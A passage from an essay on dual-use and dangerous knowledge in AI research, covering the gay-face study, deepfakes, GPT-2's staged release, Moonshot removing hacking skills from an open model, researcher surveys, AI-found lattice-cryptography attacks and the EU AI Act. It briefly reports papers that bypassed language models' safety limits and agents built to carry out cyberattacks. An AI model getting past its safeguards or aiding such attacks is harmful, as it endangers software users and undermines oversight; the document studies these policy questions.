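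Senent and Bueso prefer the term "dangerous knowledge", though they mostly use the standard "forbidden knowledge". Their term usefully describes a risk without implying what should be done about it, but it is an odd choice for them because they have already decided that some of this research should be forbidden.

Their title refers to Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher who attended the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust. Arendt concluded that people can do monstrous things because they don't think about what they are doing, and called this the banality of evil. Senent and Bueso apply the idea to algorithms, which follow instructions without considering the effects, and to researchers. They call Kosinski a "banal perpetrator of evil" for telling an interviewer, "I did not build the bomb. I only showed that it exists".

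The comparison is unfair to Kosinski. The interview, about psychological profiling, dates from 2016, before the face study appeared. Senent and Bueso acknowledge that when the study did appear, Kosinski and Wang warned that such software could endanger gay people's lives. Kosinski and Wang thought about the danger and decided to publish, perhaps wrongly, whereas Arendt's complaint was about people who don't think at all. The comparison doesn't work for algorithms either, because nobody can blame a program for failing to think. It better fits the anonymous programmers who kept improving free deepfake software after its creator's code went online in 2017.

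Many of their other objections to the face study are about its quality. It left out bisexual people, used only photos of white people, and treated correlation as cause. If the model only picked up stereotypes, its output was hardly knowledge.

Senent and Bueso are more persuasive about deepfakes. They cite a 2019 report which found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that all the victims were women. A journalist in India who had begun to uncover government corruption found her face on a pornographic video, received rape threats and stayed offline for months. Hagendorff mentions such cases too, but his criterion for magnitude would underrate them, since a tool that ruins thousands of women's lives one at a time could get a low score. Senent and Bueso want researchers to consider which groups a tool is likely to hurt, and how race, sex and class combine to make some people more vulnerable.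 Hagendorff's criteria lack that question and would be better with it.

### Limits on data and code

To reduce misuse, Senent and Bueso would limit access to processed data and code, both of which anyone needs to run a machine learning system. People would have to register and identify themselves before using large sets of social data. Researchers would hold back complete, ready-to-use code, or offer identified users only a demonstration. Senent and Bueso also want universities to stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, so that they have time to consider the consequences of their work.

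These proposals are practical and would slow down an amateur, but they would do less about the examples in the paper. Wang and Kosinski took their photographs from public dating profiles. Cambridge Analytica got its data from Facebook, with Facebook's consent according to Senent and Bueso. The deepfake code had been public for years. Senent and Bueso concede that no limit will work without the support of the governments, companies and researchers who hold the data and code.

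One of their examples of restricted code is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had a waiting list from June 2020 to November 2021. They say it then became "fully open access", but OpenAI had only dropped the waiting list for using the model through its interface. OpenAI kept the code, so this was still central access licensing, with looser rules for admission.

Their model is nuclear physics. They write that the idea of forbidden knowledge helped halt the development of nuclear weapons, and that the 2015 agreement with Iran applied it. But the agreement, as they describe it, limited and monitored the production of a material, enriched uranium, which Iran already knew how to make. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but they can't track a dataset copied onto a laptop in the same way.

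Nuclear research is a better precedent for secrecy than for enforcement. Shevlane and Dafoe use it as an example of knowledge that favors attackers, since the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Some machine learning research may also favor attackers, which would be a reason to keep the findings secret from the start, because there may be no physical material like uranium to control later.

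### The biologists' seven categories

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, also doubt the nuclear comparison, because nuclear weapons need rare materials and a government's effort, while small companies and even individual researchers can adapt a language model. They use biology as a precedent and propose treating research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern (DURC). They do not mention Hagendorff.

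Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapt each of the seven kinds of result on the 2007 list to language models. One covers research that disrupts immunity or makes a vaccine less effective. In their version, a society's immunity to machine-written text consists of tools such as fact-checking programs and watermarks, which are hidden signals that a machine wrote the text. They argue that language models have improved much faster than these tools, so people find it harder to tell real content from artificial. Models can also put hard-to-spot errors into computer code, legal texts and medical statements. For these reasons, they place language models in this category.

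The comparison is reasonable, but the category is much broader than the original. In biology, it covers particular experiments, such as one that makes a virus resistant to a vaccine, and excludes most virology. A close equivalent would cover a project to strip watermarks from text. Grinbaum and Adomaitis apply the category to the technology as a whole, and they drop the original exception for work with a clinical or agricultural justification. Another category, changes to the range of hosts that a germ can infect, fits less well. Hosts are potential victims, but the version for language models concerns the range of people who can afford to launch an attack.

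*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a paper on synthetic biology, objects that debates about dual-use research of concern (DURC) focus on separate "pieces" of research and ignore the less tangible obstacles to turning any one piece into a weapon. Grinbaum and Adomaitis avoid that mistake by classifying a whole field, but they lose the category's main practical use, which is helping reviewers decide which research to examine.

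They don't want to prohibit the research, and they acknowledge the difficulties. The biologists' guidelines asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", which is hard to do in a laboratory. Extra rules could hurt small teams and open science. The biggest difficulty is that DURC works mainly through government funding, while private companies pay for most large language models.

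Their recommendations are mostly about testing and releasing models. They want standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who try to make a model misbehave, better training data, watermarks, and clear rules on who is responsible when something goes wrong. They also want developers to publish the test results with the model, which would increase disclosure. They warn against filtering so much that the models' language becomes sterile. They say the DURC label itself would add largely "symbolic and political value". A government could get most of the practical benefits by requiring the tests.

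## What the evidence says about withholding research

Few AI researchers deny that openness is valuable or that people can misuse research. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya trace disagreements about withholding research to different beliefs about how much harm misuse and secrecy cause, whether withholding works, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. More dangerous systems have since arrived, and several developers have tried withholding some of their work. There is now some evidence on whether this works, though most of it comes from single cases with nothing to compare them to.

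### GPT-2's nine months

When OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared misuse. That version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. OpenAI released larger versions in May (355 million) and August (774 million), then the full model (1.5 billion) on November 5. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the time between releases let it study risks and benefits as the models grew.

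Other teams replicated GPT-2 before the nine months were over, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Soon afterward, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published their own version of the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in rented computing. They had adapted the code for Grover, the fake-news generator, so the Grover team's openness made it easier to replicate the model OpenAI had withheld. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that models of this kind were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

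Restraint spread for a while, but a single team was enough to end the protection it gave. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator, and a student in Munich who had announced a copy in June chose not to publish it. These decisions are better evidence for Hagendorff's claim that moral behavior is contagious than his studies of solar panels, because the people who made them worked in the same field and knew what OpenAI had done.

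In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but not that any had done so.

The lack of known misuse is hard to interpret. The delay may have prevented misuse, GPT-2 may have been too incoherent to be worth misusing, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI expected more misuse once text generators became more reliable, and admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. The months without known misuse don't prove the delay's critics right either, since the full model was unavailable for most of that time.

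OpenAI and its partners used the delay for research, which taught people more about the problem but did not produce a remedy. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI sensibly treated this small difference as a reason to release the full model, since abusers already had the August version. In August OpenAI had thought that a usable detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but in November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text.

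OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Nobody could have kept such a model rare for long. OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, and by February 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could match the result for $72, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026). Restrictions on later models have sometimes failed much sooner. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers, and somebody leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

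Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that openly available models trailed the best private ones by six to ten months at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports. The institute later estimated the gap at four to seven months. This is a rough guide to how much time a leading laboratory gains by keeping a model private. A few months is enough time to fix a lot of software, but far too little to change how people judge what they read.

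### Removing the dangerous skill

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a different kind of restraint in October 2026. It planned to release the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Weights are the full set of learned numbers in a model, and anyone with enough computing power can run them. Nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them, so Moonshot first removed cyberattack material from the training, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. It promised to publish the weights by November 4.

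Moonshot unintentionally trained a model that could hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, traces this ability to security content in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. Moonshot cut both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and then tested how often different models could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
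| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. They did not keep a strong hacking tool away from the public. Moonshot had the more modest aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and on this test it succeeded. Without the cuts, its model would have beaten DeepSeek's.

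Moonshot adds that the released model is weaker at hacking than private models that have been on sale for at least three months. It also argues that open access helps people check old code that rarely gets a security review. That is a fair point, since defenders can fix software flaws. But a standard based on what competitors have released loosens whenever one of them releases a stronger model, so developers who stay just behind the leader can keep releasing more dangerous models without breaking it.

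Hagendorff's grades of availability don't cover this approach, because they rank what a developer releases, whereas Moonshot changed the model itself. One clear advantage over staged release is that the protection doesn't end on a fixed date. But people who have the weights can train the model further, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2, and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed.

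### What researchers do without rules

OpenAI and Moonshot had staff to study misuse, but most researchers don't. Between April and June 2022, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology. Most respondents (77%) considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Another 22.7% relied mainly on choosing tasks that seemed hard to misuse, but didn't explain how they judged this.

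The respondents mostly considered misuse while planning a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper, when they would have had a finished model or dataset and could have judged the danger much better. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institutions.

These percentages are not very reliable because only 48 of the 256 people who started the survey finished it, and almost all were in Europe or North America. They probably overstate the field's concern about misuse, since people who care about misuse are more likely to complete a 23-question survey on it.

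In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) reviewed 54 published papers from 2023 to 2026 about language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks for security testing. In 57% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that others could misuse their work, but they reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15%.

The researchers were much more careful about safety inside their own laboratories than outside them. In 91% of the papers, they described how they had kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment. But 39% had released their code, and only 7% said they had withheld it or limited access for security reasons. In nine papers, the researchers had bypassed a language model's safety limits, and none of them reported telling the company that made the model.

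Some researchers may have taken precautions that they didn't mention, so the review is better evidence of what they reported than of what they did. The result is still discouraging, because computer security has the strongest tradition of responsible disclosure of any field near machine learning. That tradition seems to cover flaws better than tools. In the one paper that described a new conventional flaw, the researchers had told the vendor. When the danger came from a program the researchers had written themselves, there was no vendor to tell, and most of them offered defenders no advice.

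### What conferences require

Conferences have begun to set ethics requirements for papers. All six security conferences that Happe and Cito checked for 2026 have some and reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply. USENIX Security, the strictest, requires authors to identify the people their work affects, weigh the harms against the benefits, and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also describe what they did to reduce the risks, or list the risks that remain. Two of the other conferences cover ethics in a sentence or two.

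None of the six requires every paper to discuss dual use. USENIX Security and another conference, CCS, say authors should address it in some cases, and the other four don't list it. Machine learning conferences are not much stricter. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to complete a checklist or have their papers rejected. The checklist included questions about harmful uses and about safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, but authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason.

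These rules are close to the pre-publication risk assessment that Hagendorff wants, and USENIX's improve on his criteria in that they also make authors consider the benefits. However, they apply late in a project, when a researcher who has spent a year on the work has a strong incentive to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. Most of the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed predate the 2026 rules, so it is too early to tell whether authors will now do more or only write longer ethics sections.

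### Two discoveries about encryption

In 2019 Maurice Chiodo and Toby Clifton described mathematicians who said they would put a code-breaking algorithm online at once. Hagendorff quotes these mathematicians too. Anthropic handled similar findings very differently when it had them to publish in November 2026. An internal version of its Claude model had found results about lattice cryptography, including a new method of attack. Lattice cryptography is a family of codes meant to withstand future quantum computers.

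Anthropic showed the results to several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. The same day, the cryptographers, as a new panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the attack needs far more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already impractical. It would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest settings of the American standards (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The group expects others to improve the attack, and advised organizations to choose the highest security level they can and to combine different kinds of code. On December 3, the American standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

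This was a good way to publish a worrying result. The attack was useless to criminals, so there was little reason to hide it, and the two-week delay let expert advice come out on the same day as the papers. But rumors spread while the results were private, including false claims on social media that RSA, a much older and widely used code, had been broken. Secrecy is harder to keep in a small field when everyone can guess that something is going on.

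Two days later, American security agencies disclosed that AI companies had told them about other discoveries, which affect some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer codes. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that at least one discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's papers. Its technology chief would not name the affected algorithms, and referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why it was secret (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

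Hagendorff wanted his state AI agency to do almost exactly this. The agencies have apparently treated the more usable discovery more strictly, which fits his criteria. But nobody outside them can check their judgment. A bank can follow the general advice to update its encryption, but it doesn't know whether its own systems are among those at risk. The NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so it has a reason to value a weakness that other people don't know about. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, but the secrecy would probably hide any.

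Anthropic decided for itself which experts would see its lattice results, and for how long. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a new model. One reason is that reviewers chosen by the developer may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering findings. The same worry applies to scientific results, especially if a few companies' models begin to make most of the important discoveries.

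### Secrecy for commercial reasons

Hagendorff warned that organizations might withhold results to make money and claim to be acting out of caution. Laboratories withhold research for commercial reasons, sometimes openly. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed nothing about the model's size, design or training data, and cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay publishing some strategic papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position.

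The two motives are hard to separate because they often lead to the same decision. A detailed account of how to train a powerful model would help both a rival company and anyone who wanted to misuse such a model. Commercial secrecy also hinders cooperation on safety. OpenAI found it difficult to discuss GPT-2 with other organizations in 2019 because this meant talking candidly about unreleased products and it was unclear whom to approach.

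How a laboratory handles withheld work is better evidence of its motive than the reason it gives. OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the full GPT-2, reported what they found and released the model within the year. Anthropic gave its lattice results to people who could have embarrassed it. Neither company gained an obvious commercial advantage from the delay itself, though both got publicity. A company that keeps its methods secret indefinitely and lets nobody outside examine the supposed danger gives the public no reason to believe that its motive is safety.

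### Banning the use

European law leaves most decisions about withholding research to researchers and instead restricts some uses of the technology, much as Marchant and Pope recommended. Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned selling, deploying or using systems that sort individual people by their biometric data, such as images of their faces, to infer their sexual orientation. The ban also covers inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sex life. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

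The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A European university could therefore repeat the face study and publish the results without breaking the Act, although data-protection law would still limit how it used the photographs. An employer who used the same software to screen job applicants would break the Act. Lawmakers can write such a rule without predicting where research will lead, but they have to know that the use is possible. This gives some support to Kosinski and Wang's argument for publishing, even if their paper had nothing to do with this ban.

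The law gives the least protection against the most dangerous uses. It exempts purely personal use, so it may not stop someone from running the software at home on a neighbor's photographs. It also does not bind the police of a country outside the European Union that punishes homosexuality with death, and a paper published legally in Europe is available there the same day.
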